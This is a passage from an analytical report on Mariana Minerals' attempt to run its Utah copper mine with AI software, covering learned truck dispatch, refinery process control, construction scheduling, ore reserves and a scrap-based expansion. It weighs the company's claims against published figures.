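A penalty for dangerous choices makes them less likely but does not rule them out, so safety should not depend on what the policy has learned. Designers can instead remove forbidden destinations, such as a road closed for blasting, before the policy chooses. They can also leave driving to a separate system that obeys speed limits, keeps trucks inside a permitted area and stops for obstacles, whatever order it receives. Mariana's division of work with Pronto would allow this, because MineOS can choose the destination while Pronto's system controls the truck.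 Mariana has not described which limits MineOS cannot override, or who can override them.

### How much learned dispatch gained in simulation

Meng and colleagues tested their policy in the OpenMines simulator, which they set up using 2022 data from the Huolinhe North coal mine in China. The simulated mine had 71 trucks, 21 shovels, five loading sites and five dumping sites. They compared the trained policy with several simple rules.

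| Dispatch method | Tonnes produced | Learned policy's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 11,059 | – |
| Shortest processing time | 9,018 | 23% |
| Shortest queue | 8,690 | 27% |
| Random destination | 8,219 | 35% |
| Fixed groups of trucks | 7,402 | 49% |
| Nearest site | 7,265 | 52% |

Sending trucks to random destinations outperformed sending them to the nearest one, which shows how much a bad rule can hurt performance when roads and loading sites are crowded. The learned policy produced more than the shortest-processing-time rule despite more total waiting time, so waiting is an imperfect guide to output, as critics of the simple rules argue.

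The size of the gain is less certain than the table suggests. Meng and colleagues write that the learned policy was about 10% better overall than the teacher rule, but their results show 23%, and they do not explain the difference. The comparison behind the 49% advantage over fixed groups is also generous, because the simulated fixed groups always used the nearest dumping site, which suited the road layout badly. Fixed allocation is common in real mines, but an experienced dispatcher would probably notice the resulting queue and change the plan. The 10% figure is a more sensible starting point for what a well-run mine might gain, before allowing for differences between simulation and reality.

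Fleet size matters even more for Mariana. When the researchers varied the number of trucks, the learned policy still beat the simple rules in medium and large fleets but did worse than them in small ones. They suggest that small fleets had fewer random events, so the policy faced conditions it hadn't trained on. Training on a small fleet might solve that problem, but the policy would still have less to improve, since a few trucks seldom get in each other's way.

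Copper One probably needed only a few trucks at its old output of about 2,500 tonnes of copper a year. At the earlier illustrative ratio of 250 tonnes of ore per tonne of copper, and with an assumed three tonnes of waste per tonne of ore, the mine would move about 6,800 tonnes of rock a day. A 60-tonne truck on a 28-minute cycle could move about 2,050 tonnes in 16 working hours, so three or four trucks would be enough. These are not Mariana's figures, and the real grade, waste and distances could change the answer considerably. If the estimate is roughly right, better dispatching would add little until the mine becomes much larger, though driverless trucks could still save labour before then.

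Field evidence for learned dispatch is also thin. *Mining Optimization Laboratory Report Thirteen* (Badiozamani, Pourrahimian and colleagues, 2025), a collection of research from the University of Alberta, describes deep reinforcement learning as little used in mining compared with other industries. A simulation in the collection compared driverless with conventional haulage, rather than dispatch methods, and found that driverless haulage moved 20.3% more material over one week at a gold deposit. If output rises in Utah, Mariana will have to separate the effect of trucks that need no breaks from that of MineOS. It could do so by running the same driverless trucks under MineOS on some shifts and under a human dispatcher or a simple rule on others.

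### Why a real pit is harder than a simulated one

A simulator contains only the problems its designers thought to include. Meng and colleagues list several routine disruptions in open pits, such as maintenance, shovels waiting for a blast, and temporary road closures. Training can include random versions of these events, but it is less useful for a rare combination, such as a loader failing just after rain has closed the alternative road. A small mine also has few spare machines to cover for a mistake.

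Bad weather affects both the trucks and the dispatch software. Dust or snow can stop a camera-guided truck, while a wet road slows every truck and makes the predicted arrival times wrong. If MineOS keeps using dry-weather times, it will send trucks to shovels that are not ready for them. It would need to detect the change quickly from the trucks' speeds, or let a supervisor enter it.

The software also works from incomplete data about the rock. Geologists estimate the copper content of each block from a limited number of samples, so a load marked as ore may contain too little copper to be worth leaching, and one marked as waste may be valuable. A dispatch system can therefore send loads to the wrong place even if it delivers them all on time. Simulation studies that measure only tonnes do not account for this loss. Readings from Mariana's drill might help by showing where the rock changes,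 although a change in hardness does not necessarily mean a change in copper content.

Human drivers add uncertainty because they may slow down, take a different route or stop for reasons the software cannot observe. Mixed traffic is possible on a large scale. Cooper reports in *Autonomous mining's next challenge* that the Chinese company CiDi ran 56 driverless trucks among about 500 manned vehicles at a coal mine, but the Alberta researchers recommend separate roads for the two. Separation makes traffic safer and more predictable, but it takes space and leaves dispatch software fewer routes to choose from.

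Driverless trucks can create their own congestion. InvestMETS's *Mining Autonomy 2.0 era takes shape* quotes Kal Ruberg, then chief innovation officer of the Canadian miner Teck, on how trucks following identical rules bunch up and form queues in unpredictable places. This supports Mariana's plan to coordinate the whole fleet, but it also suggests that a dispatch policy trained on simulated trucks may perform differently once it directs Pronto's trucks.

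Some of the most useful information may be outside the dispatch system. In *Breaking down silos*, Gonzalez reports that Nokia Bell Labs researchers who watched mine supervisors at work found that several haul trucks could end up waiting for fuel at once because nobody had coordinated refuelling with production. Solving the problem required combining information on fuel levels, the state of the refuelling station and production priorities. Supervisors often made such decisions using knowledge built up over decades. Mariana seats programmers beside operators, which could help it capture that knowledge, and owning the mine gives it access to all the data. These advantages may matter more than its choice of learning algorithm.

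### How far the Utah mine is automated

Mariana's announcements suggest more automation than the details support. In April 2026, the company said mining was resuming with autonomous systems and "autonomous orchestration active from day one", and in August it repeated that mining had restarted under autonomous orchestration. But Sandvik was still commissioning the drill that April, and Khodayari told The Salt Lake Tribune that Mariana was introducing the technology in stages, with loaders to follow later. MineOS may have been issuing some orders from the first day, but the mine could not have been fully autonomous by then.

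| Work | What is public | What Mariana has not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Hauling | Driverless trucks run at the site; in August, people still drove a handful of the mine's vehicles | Number of trucks, tonnes they have moved, hours between human interventions |
| Drilling | One Sandvik rig on site, with AutoMine commissioning under way in April | Whether the rig now drills routinely without an operator controlling it |
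| Loading | Automation planned for a later stage | When it will start, and whether the loaders will drive themselves or work by remote control |
| Dispatch | Mariana says it uses reinforcement learning | The algorithm, the simulator, the share of orders that people change, and any comparison with a human dispatcher |

One of the most useful figures would be how many hours the machines run between human interventions. A truck that needs help once a week and one that needs help every half hour are both driverless, but the second needs almost constant attention from someone in the control room. For MineOS, the equivalent figure is how often a person overrides it. Roberts writes that outsiders have trouble verifying claims about coordinated autonomous mines in both the United States and China.

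In the August CNBC interview that InvestMETS quotes, Caldwell set a much more demanding target of "no humans in the mining operation" by the end of 2026. He did not define the phrase. It presumably means nobody would work in the pit or drive a machine there during normal production, since Mariana Minerals (2026) said in April that human operators "remain central" as supervisors of the autonomous systems. Technicians would still have to repair trucks, and Mariana plans to hire more people at the site.

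To meet even this narrower version, Mariana would have to automate or remotely control its loaders, its road-maintenance vehicles, and the loading of explosives into blast holes. Other companies are still working on some of these jobs. Cooper reports that CiDi's most popular product combines driverless trucks with excavators that people operate remotely, and that its robot for loading explosives into blast holes had only recently left the production line.

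Mariana could also meet the target through remote control, without achieving the autonomy it wants. If every loader operator moved to a control room, the pit would contain no people, but the mine might need just as many operators.

By early December 2026, less than a month before Caldwell's deadline, Mariana had not announced that it had removed people from the mining operation. It also had not published operating figures that would show how close it was.

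## How would the software run a refinery and speed up construction?

A truck can deliver ore to the heap in minutes, but extracting the copper may take months. Mariana wants PlantOS to control this slower, chemical process. CapitalProjectOS is meant to help the company build mines and refineries faster.

### From a heap of rock to a sheet of copper

In a heap leach, crews stack the crushed ore on a pad with a waterproof liner and lay pipes over the top that drip dilute sulphuric acid. Oxide minerals dissolve in the acid directly. For copper oxide, the reaction is:

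CuO + H₂SO₄ → CuSO₄ + H₂O

Sulphides also need something to pull electrons away from the mineral, and dissolved iron does this. Each Fe³⁺ ion takes one electron and becomes Fe²⁺. For chalcocite, a common copper sulphide:

Cu₂S + 4Fe³⁺ → 2Cu²⁺ + 4Fe²⁺ + S

Bacteria in the heap use oxygen to turn Fe²⁺ back into Fe³⁺, which can then react with more ore. Without them, the Fe³⁺ would soon run out. The bacteria need air, moisture and a suitable temperature, so a cold or airless part of the heap releases copper more slowly.

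The liquid that drains from the heap usually holds only a few grams of copper per litre, along with iron and other impurities. In solvent extraction, pumps mix it with an organic liquid containing a compound that binds copper much more readily than iron. The two liquids then separate in a settling tank, much as oil separates from vinegar. If RH stands for the binding compound, the reaction is:

2RH + Cu²⁺ ⇌ R₂Cu + 2H⁺

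The reaction is reversible. In weak acid, copper moves into the organic liquid. Operators then mix that liquid with much stronger acid, which reverses the reaction and releases the copper into a cleaner, more concentrated solution. The weak acid returns to the heap.

In electrowinning, the concentrated solution flows through tanks of alternating metal plates. An electric current deposits copper on the negative plates, the cathodes, and splits water at the positive ones, producing oxygen and acid. The copper sheets are ready after about a week. This step regenerates about 1.5 tonnes of acid per tonne of copper, the same amount that dissolving a tonne of copper from copper oxide consumes. Most of the acid a copper oxide mine has to buy therefore replaces acid lost to other minerals, such as carbonates.

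The table gives typical conditions for this kind of plant, not measurements from Utah.

| Step | Operators can measure | Operators can adjust | A change shows after | Common problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heap leaching | Flow, acidity, temperature, copper and iron in the liquid that drains out | Acid strength, drip rate, air supply, which areas receive acid | Weeks to months | Liquid runs down a few channels and misses most of the ore; clay blocks the flow |
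| Solvent extraction | Copper in each stream, flow rates, liquid levels in the settlers | Ratio of the two liquids, mixing speed, amount of binding compound | Minutes to hours | Fine solids stop the liquids separating; organic liquid escapes into the next step |
| Electrowinning | Voltage, current, temperature, copper and acid in the solution | Current, flow, temperature, additives that keep the deposit smooth | Seconds for voltage, hours to days for metal quality | Rough copper grows across the gap and causes a short circuit; impurities spoil the sheet |

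The Utah site shows how slowly a heap responds. Mariana Minerals says the refinery kept operating after mining stopped in late 2024, so it presumably spent more than a year recovering copper from ore already on the pad.

Slow feedback makes learning difficult. An operator who changes the flow through a settling tank in the morning can judge the result that afternoon, but if a change to the acid takes 60 days to show, the operator can get only about six separate results a year from the same section of heap, and the weather will have changed between them.

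### How much money better control could save

Electrowinning is the easiest step to cost because the amount of copper depends directly on the current. One ampere-hour deposits 1.186 grams of copper if all of the current goes into depositing metal. In practice, some of it goes into side reactions with iron or leaks away through short circuits. The current efficiency is the share that does deposit copper, and it determines the electricity needed:

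kWh per tonne = 1,000 × cell voltage ÷ (1.186 × current efficiency)

At 2.0 volts and 90% efficiency, a tonne of copper needs about 1,870 kWh. Mariana's target of 50,000 tonnes a year would therefore take about 94 GWh a year, or 11 MW on average. The site's previous output of about 2,500 tonnes would take about 0.5 MW.

| Cell voltage | Current efficiency | Electricity per tonne | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
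| 2.0 V | 90% | 1,870 kWh | – |
| 2.0 V | 95% | 1,780 kWh | 5% |
| 1.9 V | 90% | 1,780 kWh | 5% |
| 1.9 V | 95% | 1,690 kWh | 10% |

Better control could achieve such savings by detecting short circuits sooner and keeping the solution at the right temperature and strength. It cannot reduce the minimum energy the reaction requires, since even a perfect cell needs about 0.9 volts.

The savings are also small compared with the value of the metal. At an assumed price of 8 cents per kWh, electrowinning costs about $150 a tonne, roughly 1% of August's copper price. Cutting that by 10% would save $15 a tonne, or about $750,000 a year at 50,000 tonnes. That would account for very little of the claimed 30% cut in the site's refining cost.

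Getting more copper out of the heap would be worth much more than the electricity saving. Suppose better leaching raised the plant's copper recovery from 80% to 82%. The same ore would yield 2.5% more metal. At 50,000 tonnes a year, that is another 1,250 tonnes, worth about $17.5 million at $14,000 a tonne, before the extra processing costs. This is more than 20 times the electricity saving, but it depends on improving leaching, which is the slowest step and the one where operators have the least information.

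Other costs would hardly change. Mariana would still have to dig and crush the rock, build leach pads and replace the acid that carbonates consume. PlantOS could keep operators from adding more acid than the ore needs, and it might reduce the number of people on each shift.

### How PlantOS differs from ordinary process control

Refineries already automate much of their work. At the lowest level, a controller opens or closes a valve to keep a flow or temperature at a chosen value, called a setpoint. Many large plants add advanced process control, which adjusts several setpoints together. Its usual form, model predictive control, works in a repeating cycle:

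1. A model predicts how the plant will respond over the next few minutes or hours.
2. The controller looks for the setpoint changes that bring the plant closest to its targets without breaking any limits.
3. It makes the first change, takes new measurements and calculates again.

The model is usually linear, meaning that doubling a change doubles its predicted effect. Engineers build it by moving one setpoint at a time and recording the response. A linear model works well close to normal conditions, but less well if the plant behaves differently at high and low rates or if its raw material changes.

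Learned controllers replace the linear model with a neural network, which can represent more complicated relationships. Imubit, which sells them to oil refineries, says in the refining trade magazine PTQ's *Catalysis 2026 Issue* (2026) that refineries may update their planning models monthly although conditions can change hourly, whereas its controllers can optimise the plant every few minutes. The comparison is a little unfair, because the monthly updates apply to the planning models that set targets for conventional predictive control, which itself recalculates every few minutes or faster.

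Mariana Minerals says PlantOS combines live readings of solution chemistry, flow, temperature and electrowinning cells. Its machine-learning models predict when the process will drift from its target, adjust chemical doses and flag equipment that needs maintenance. Existing products can do each of these jobs to some extent. PlantOS would differ mainly by using reinforcement learning to choose the setpoints and by covering every step from the heap to the finished sheet.

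Using one system for every step could help because a change that improves one step can harm another. For instance, a slower drip rate may produce a liquid richer in copper, which is easier to purify, but deliver less copper per hour to the electrowinning tanks. A single system could search for the drip rate that gives the best overall result instead of optimizing each step on its own, as separate controllers would.

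On The a16z Show, Caldwell gave two reasons for automating these decisions. Ore varies, so somebody has to keep adjusting the temperatures, flows and chemical doses, and the United States has too few people who know how to do it. The variation also makes automation harder, because a controller trained on data from earlier ore may set them poorly when trucks bring rock from a new part of the pit, or when Mariana adds copper scrap, as it plans to.

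Caldwell said the plan for Utah includes autonomous control of leaching, solvent extraction and electrowinning, with people still checking the models and monitoring the operation. Mariana has not said which setpoints PlantOS already changes without human approval.

### A learned controller at a Utah oil refinery

Big West Oil runs a refinery in North Salt Lake that can process 36,000 barrels a day. It has used reinforcement learning in closed loop, which means the software changes the plant's settings itself. Big West operations specialist Travis Legrande and Imubit's Mitchell McCloud describe the project in PTQ (2025).

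The refinery began with a debutaniser, a tower that separates lighter hydrocarbons from petrol components. The tower was too small and often flooded with liquid, which spoiled the separation. Operators ran it cautiously, so results depended on who was on shift.

The team first had to change how the refinery stored its data, because the old system compressed past readings so heavily that a model could not learn from them. It then built the controller in three steps:

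1. Software learned to estimate, from continuous sensor readings, quantities that the laboratory measured only occasionally.
2. A neural network used the plant's records to learn how the tower responded to changes, which gave the team a simulator.
3. A reinforcement-learning controller practised in the simulator, within limits that users had set. Imubit's controllers go through hundreds of thousands of simulated runs.

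The finished controller adjusted the heat supplied at the bottom of the tower and the temperature of the liquid returning to the top. PTQ reports that the tower ran much better within a day or two and that its throughput rose by 2%.

A later project dealt with diesel, which must not give off flammable vapour below a specified temperature. Operators had kept a safety margin of 5 to 10°F above that limit, which reduced diesel output. More accurate predictions let them reduce the margin by 4 to 5°F. PTQ's *Q1 2025 Issue* (2025) reports a reduction of only 2°F, from a June 2024 webinar. The smaller figure fits the article's account of operators lowering the target gradually.

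This is good evidence that learned controllers can work in a commercial plant, but weaker evidence for the size of the gain. The supplier helped write the article, which omits how long the comparison lasted and whether anything else changed at the same time. A 2% gain can still be valuable in a refinery that processes large volumes every day.

Like the oil refinery, solvent extraction and electrowinning respond quickly and sensors can track them closely, but the heap responds slowly and is harder to track. Running the tanks 2% faster would produce more copper only if the heap supplied it.

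Getting suitable data could also be difficult. PTQ recommends many years of records in which operators often changed the setpoints, because a model cannot learn the effect of a change that nobody made. The Utah refinery has made copper since 2009, so Mariana may have a long record, but its usefulness depends on how the previous owner stored the data and how much operators varied the setpoints.

The oil refinery still needed its operators after the new controller was introduced. They could switch it off, and they practised on a copy of it in simulated emergencies. Some also learned from watching it make small, continuous adjustments. They had been used to making one large change and waiting for a sample.

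Copper producers have also used AI as an adviser. McKinsey's *Inside a mining company's AI transformation* describes a 2018 trial at the Bagdad copper mine in Arizona, where staff ran the ore mill faster than they ever had. They resisted at first, fearing that the stockpile feeding the mill would fall too low, although nobody knew whether its size mattered. At Bagdad, staff had to agree to the software's recommendations, whereas PlantOS would act without them.

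### Inspection robots

A control system can react only to what its sensors measure, and plants don't have a sensor on every pipe. At Copper One, operators used to walk around the plant looking for problems. *Mariana Minerals rolls out automated inspection robot Spot at Copper One* (Arnoldi, 2026) reports that Mariana is now giving some of that work to Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. Mariana announced the plan in April, and the rollout was under way in July.

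Mariana intends the robots to patrol the pit, the leach pad and the refinery, and to send what they record to MarianaOS. Depending on their sensors, they could detect a broken drip pipe or an unusually hot electrical contact. Using robots for inspections would also keep people away from acid and heavy machinery.

Arnoldi reports that Spot removes the need for protective equipment, but this can apply only to the inspections the robot takes over, because someone still has to go in to repair a pipe. Mariana has not published how many robots it uses or what faults they have found, so it is hard to tell how much they add to an ordinary inspection round.

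### What CapitalProjectOS does

On The a16z Show, Caldwell compared CapitalProjectOS to product lifecycle management software, which manufacturers use to keep one record of a product from its first design to the factory floor. Mariana's version covers process design, engineering, purchasing, construction and commissioning, when engineers test and start up the finished plant.

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, help with engineering documents and purchasing. During construction, other algorithms match the materials on site with the remaining tasks and available workers. If a pump is late, for example, the software could move the crew assigned to install it to pipework whose parts have arrived, then reschedule everything that depends on the pump.

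In Utah, Mariana Minerals says CapitalProjectOS is managing the planned expansion by coordinating new leach pads, refinery upgrades and autonomous equipment.

Other builders already have digital tools. EY's *Unlocking value in mining capital projects* describes Advanced Work Packaging, which splits a project into small packages that managers can plan and track individually, and building information modelling, which lets engineers compare designs on a computer. CapitalProjectOS would have to improve on these as well as on spreadsheets. Its advantage may be that Mariana designs, builds and operates its own sites, so one company holds information that an owner and its contractors would otherwise have to exchange.

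The time the software saves depends on which tasks delay others. The figures below are illustrative and assume that each task starts only after the previous one is finished.

| Task | Ordinary project | With faster software |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 8 months | 4 months |
| Delivery of the slowest equipment | 14 months | 14 months |
| Installation | 6 months | 4 months |
| Commissioning | 4 months | 2 months |
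| Total | 32 months | 24 months |

Halving the design and commissioning time and cutting installation time by a third shortens this project by only 25%, because the factory still takes 14 months to deliver the equipment. If the software let engineers order the equipment two months earlier, while they finished the rest of the design, the total would fall to 22 months. But a design change after the order could leave Mariana with the wrong machine.

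### Can software halve a project's timeline?

Mariana Minerals says MarianaOS "compresses traditional 5-to-10 year project execution timelines by roughly half". That would mean about 2.5 to 5 years per project. Mariana was founded in 2024, and InvestMETS notes that it has not existed long enough to demonstrate the claim.

"Execution" also covers only part of a mine's lead time. Permitting and building a new American mine can take more than 15 years, according to *Critical Minerals* (Price-Wright, McEntush and Caldwell, 2025). The Marimaca copper project in Chile, which will also produce cathode, shows how long the separate phases can take. Its owner, Marimaca Copper, dates the discovery to 2016. Crux Investor reports that engineers completed the detailed feasibility study in August 2025, and the project received environmental approval that November. The owner planned to decide on construction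 in the second half of 2026 and aims to produce the first copper in 2029.

The table combines those dates with Caldwell's estimates for construction and for reaching full output.

| Phase | Duration | What software could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration and studies | About 9 years at Marimaca | Modelling the deposit, comparing designs | Drilling, laboratory tests |
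| Permits | Approval 3 months after Marimaca's study; the earlier work overlapped with exploration | Preparing applications | Official review, public consultation, lawsuits |
| Finance | Up to about a year after approval, under Marimaca's plan | Preparing data for lenders | Negotiation, waiting for better metal prices |
| Construction | Up to 5 years (Caldwell); about 2 to 3 years planned at Marimaca | Design, purchasing, scheduling | Equipment deliveries, earthworks, bad weather |
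| Commissioning and reaching full output | 3 to 5 years (Caldwell) | Finding faults, tuning the plant | Repairs, waiting for the heap to respond |

If Marimaca takes 2.5 years to build and another four to reach full output, the whole process from discovery to full production would take about 17 years. Halving the construction and ramp-up times would save a little over three years, or about 19% of the total. Mariana avoids most of the exploration time by buying deposits that others have found, so the proportional saving on its own projects could be larger. However, buying existing deposits does not help the country find new ones any faster.

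The claim also depends on what counts as a traditional timeline. McKinsey's *The capex crystal ball* covers 80 mining projects worldwide, with budgets from $0.3 billion to more than $5 billion and timelines from under two years to eight. Some ordinary projects were faster than Mariana's halved range, although the two sets of figures may not cover the same phases. Because Mariana chooses small sites, a fair test would compare it with other small projects of the same type. Mariana has not named its benchmark for construction or commissioning.

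Projects often take longer than planned, which leaves room for the software to speed them up. Darryn Quayle, a vice president at the engineering company Worley, discussed the industry's delays and cost overruns in S&P Global's *Worley launches global initiative to fast-track critical minerals projects* (2025). Worley was inviting miners, lenders and equipment makers to work on the problem together for 12 months. It sells engineering services, so it has an interest in this effort.

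Construction software would not prevent every delay. Marimaca's owner once expected to finish its feasibility study in late 2024 and start production in 2028. It finished the study about eight months late and pushed the planned start of production to 2029, both before it had decided to build.

Mariana's Texas lithium plant is the first real test of its claim that software can speed up construction. The company plans to start commercial production roughly 13 to 20 months after breaking ground. Meeting that schedule would support the claim, but the plant would also have to reach full output quickly. The four-month restart in Utah is weaker evidence because the pit, leach pad and refinery already existed.

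### Ten projects in ten years

Mariana's goal is ten projects in ten years. Price-Wright and McEntush say established companies take 12 years to bring a single lithium project into production.

To meet the goal, Mariana must complete one project a year on average. If each takes 2.5 to 5 years, it will need about three to five under way at any time. At the traditional 5 to 10 years, it would need five to ten. Faster construction would reduce both the money tied up in unfinished plants and the number of experienced managers the company needs. Mariana has not said whether a project counts when it starts production or only when it reaches full output, or when the ten years began. If they began with the company's founding in 2024, a project that takes five years would have to start by 2029 to count.

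In July 2025, Price-Wright and McEntush wrote that Mariana had three American sites under development, for lithium, copper and nickel, and would deliver its first refined product by the end of the year. Mariana owned a source of refined copper by then, but only because it had bought the Utah site, whose refinery was already running.

The nickel site has since disappeared from Mariana's public list of projects. In April 2026, Mariana Minerals called Copper One its "second active project", alongside the lithium plant in Texas, and mentioned no third. It also had two active projects when it announced the Series B. In August, Caldwell told Garfinkle that the company was "looking at" nickel among several other metals, which suggests that its nickel plans were at an earlier stage than development. Mariana has not publicly explained the change. It may have dropped the site, paused it or never taken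 it beyond preliminary work.

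## Can the Utah mine grow from 2,500 to 50,000 tonnes of copper a year?

Copper One is Mariana's only producing site, and the company wants it to produce 50,000 tonnes of copper a year by 2030, about 20 times its recent output. The site has never produced more than about a fifth of the target in a year. At 50,000 tonnes a year, the site's known copper would run out in about six years, so the target probably depends on scrap as well as ore.

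### Two earlier shutdowns

An earlier developer expected the site to produce 40 million pounds (about 18,000 tonnes) of copper a year for at least eight years, according to Western Mining History. Commercial production resumed in 2006, but mining and crushing stopped in January 2008, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Lisbon Valley SxEw copper mine*. The operator, Constellation Copper, declared bankruptcy that year.

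Lisbon Valley Mining Company took over in 2009. Mariana says copper production at the site began that year, although the leach heap is three years older. The new owner lasted much longer than the earlier developer but also missed that developer's target. Output peaked at about 10,000 tons a year, according to *Lisbon Valley Mine reopens with AI, robots* (Thompson, 2026). The refinery was probably not the limit, because the mine's former website, under the name Lisbon Valley Copper Corp., lists the capacity of the site's infrastructure as 54 million pounds (24,500 tonnes) a year.

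Lisbon Valley Mining Company estimated in its *Plan of Operations* (2023), filed with the federal Bureau of Land Management, that the existing pits would last about four more years. That implies around 6,000 tonnes of copper a year from newly mined ore. *Utah Mining 2023* (Rupke, Mills and colleagues, 2024) reports that mining moved from the Centennial pit to a second pit, GTO, in the second half of 2023. The mine fell well short of 6,000 tonnes, and mining stopped again in late 2024.

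Neither shutdown followed a collapse in the copper price. Copper was expensive in January 2008 and did not crash until that autumn. In late 2024 it sold for about $9,000 a tonne. The site's main problem seems to have been its costs, which Mariana's software is supposed to reduce. But copper has since risen above $14,000, which would make the mine much more profitable even without the software, so a profit in Utah would not be enough to show that automation works.

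### The four-month restart

Mariana took over the mine in December 2025, according to FOX 13 News' *Copper mine in southeast Utah reopens with robots and other autonomous tech*. It resumed mining in April 2026 and marked the restart with a ceremonial blast on the 27th. Lori Maughan, a county commissioner who welcomed the purchase, told FOX 13 that residents had seen the mine "come and go, come and go".

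Four months is quick for a new owner, but the site already had its pit, leach pad, permits and a working refinery. Mariana had also been preparing for at least a year, starting before it owned the site. Caldwell wrote shortly before the restart that the company had spent the previous 12 months developing software and autonomous systems with the existing staff, so that work must have begun by spring 2025.

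After the first blast, crews still had to crush, stack and leach the ore before the mine could produce copper. Thompson drove past on a Sunday soon afterwards and saw one haul truck in the pit. Its engine seemed to be running and its cab looked empty, but it was not hauling anything. The previous owner had planned to run shifts seven days a week. A single Sunday is weak evidence of how the mine was running, but by early December 2026 Mariana had released no production figures for the months since the restart.

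### How much copper the site holds

The amount of ore a mine needs depends on its grade and on how much of the copper the plant recovers:

ore needed = copper produced ÷ (grade × recovery)

Producing 50,000 tonnes of copper a year would require about 18 million tonnes of ore annually at, for instance, a grade of 0.4% and a recovery of 70%. The published figures for Lone Wolf, the site's largest deposit, are less favourable.

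Lisbon Valley Mining Company planned a new open pit there with 60 million short tons (54 million tonnes) of ore containing 336 million pounds of copper, a grade of 0.28%. The company expected to recover 79% of the copper. At that rate, producing 50,000 tonnes of copper a year would take about 23 million tonnes of ore a year and exhaust the pit in less than two and a half years.

The table shows the company's end-of-2022 estimates for the whole site, converted into tonnes. In-situ recovery means dissolving copper underground and pumping the liquid to the surface.

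| Source of copper | Copper in the ground or heap (tonnes) | Expected recovery | Recoverable copper (tonnes) | Years at 50,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ore already on the heap | 25,400 | 50% | 12,700 | 0.3 |
| Existing pits (Centennial and GTO) | 30,400 | 80% | 24,500 | 0.5 |
| Lone Wolf pit | 152,400 | 79% | 121,100 | 2.4 |
| GTO, in-situ recovery | 36,300 | 56% | 20,400 | 0.4 |
| Lone Wolf, in-situ recovery | 197,300 | 52% | 102,500 | 2.1 |
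| Total | 441,800 | | 281,200 | 5.6 |

The total includes some copper that the mine has since produced, as well as Lone Wolf's in-situ copper, which Mariana does not have permission to extract. Without in-situ recovery, the heap and pits hold about 158,000 tonnes of recoverable copper, or a little over three years' output at the target rate.

Even these figures assume better recovery than the mine has achieved. It has recovered about 65–75% of the available copper, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Aquifer Exemption Record of Decision* (2025), a ruling on in-situ recovery. At 70%, the Lone Wolf pit would yield about 107,000 tonnes instead of 121,000. At a copper price of $14,000 a tonne, each percentage point of recovery from that pit is worth about $21 million.

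Another estimate gives a higher ore grade but not a longer mine life. InvestMETS's *Silicon Valley miner ready to boot up* cites a Utah Geological Survey estimate of 36.7 million tonnes of reserves at 0.51% copper. At 79% recovery, that would yield about 148,000 tonnes of copper, or about three years of production at the target rate. InvestMETS does not date the estimate, and the mine may already have dug up some of this ore.

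More drilling could extend the mine's life. Mariana controls about 10,000 acres, and the table leaves out a third deposit, Flying Diamond. The company says the expansion will use "additional proven deposits on the property", but it does not name them or say how much copper they hold. "Proven" normally describes the most certain class of reserves, ore that engineers have measured closely and expect to mine at a profit. A detailed public reserve estimate would show whether Mariana means that.

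### How much rock the mine would have to move

To reach the Lone Wolf ore, Lisbon Valley Mining Company expected to remove 248 million short tons of waste rock, about four tons for every ton of ore. Counting both ore and waste, the mine would move about 2,300 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper. At 50,000 tonnes of copper a year, that comes to more than 300,000 tonnes of rock a day.

The previous owner planned a fleet that could move up to 100,000 short tons (91,000 tonnes) a day. This presumably included both ore and waste, since mining that much ore alone would empty the Lone Wolf pit in under two years. At that combined rate, the pit would take more than eight years to mine and would yield about 14,000 tonnes of copper a year. All the recoverable copper in the table also averages about 14,000 tonnes a year over the 20-year life the company expected.

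Mariana's target is therefore about three and a half times what its predecessor planned for the same deposits. Faster mining could still make sense, because money earned sooner is worth more and today's copper price may not last. But it would require more trucks, crushers and leach pads, which Mariana would use for fewer years. The mine would need about 150 trucks of the 60-tonne size assumed earlier for the dispatch estimate. A fleet that large would give MineOS much more opportunity to reduce queues than the handful of trucks the old output required.

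The schedule is also tight. To grow from 2,500 tonnes in 2026 to 50,000 in 2030, output would have to more than double every year. The previous owner allowed 6 to 12 months to build the new leach pad, ponds and roads for Lone Wolf. Crews would then have to clear the waste above the ore, and leaching the copper would take several more months. Mariana has not published a date for opening the pit.

If the former website's figure of 24,500 tonnes a year is still accurate, the refinery can handle about half the target. Mariana could reach 10,000 or 20,000 tonnes mainly by feeding it more copper, but reaching 50,000 would also require roughly doubling the refinery's capacity.

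### How scrap could help

Mariana counts recycled copper towards the 50,000 tonnes, which makes the target easier to reach. Caldwell writes that scrap will be "a meaningful contributor", but Mariana has not disclosed how much it expects to use. The next table shows how much the amount of scrap matters, assuming that all newly mined copper comes from rock like Lone Wolf's and that the heap and pits together supply 158,000 tonnes.

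| Share of output from scrap | Copper from ore each year (tonnes) | Rock moved each day (tonnes) | Years the heap and pits would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 316,000 | 3.2 |
| 25% | 37,500 | 237,000 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 25,000 | 158,000 | 6.3 |
| 75% | 12,500 | 79,000 | 12.7 |

Only the last row fits within the previous owner's planned mining rate. If Mariana keeps to that rate and does not use in-situ recovery, scrap would have to supply more than 70% of the target.

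Scrap does not have to go through the leach heap. Copper metal barely dissolves in dilute sulphuric acid alone, but it does if the plant adds oxygen:

2Cu + O₂ + 2H₂SO₄ → 2CuSO₄ + 2H₂O

The result is the same copper sulphate solution that ore produces. If the scrap is clean, the solution could go almost straight to electrowinning. Otherwise, solvent extraction could first remove most of the zinc, nickel and other metals. As with copper oxide ore, electrowinning would regenerate the acid. Mariana has not published its own design, which may differ.

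This route suits mixed or impure scrap best. Manufacturers can remelt clean copper wire without refining it. Impure scrap usually goes to a smelter, which casts it into anodes for electrorefining. Electrorefining needs much less electricity than electrowinning because the copper is already metal. Mariana would use more power in its tanks but would not need to build a furnace. It would still have to strip off plastic and sort the scrap, and batches would vary. Caldwell expects PlantOS to manage that variation.

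Scrap is plentiful. The United States exported nearly 950,000 tonnes of it in 2024, according to Caldwell, so even 37,500 tonnes a year would be only about 4% of that. It is less clear whether Mariana can buy it cheaply enough. Sellers know what copper is worth, and Mariana would have to outbid other buyers and pay to transport the scrap to a remote part of Utah.

Scrap could raise output sooner than a new pit, because the refinery seems to have about 22,000 tonnes of unused capacity. However, growth from scrap would be weaker evidence for Mariana's idea of AI-run mines. A site that produced 12,500 tonnes from ore and 37,500 from scrap would meet the target, but its success would depend more on buying and refining scrap than on driverless trucks.

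### What the expansion would cost and earn

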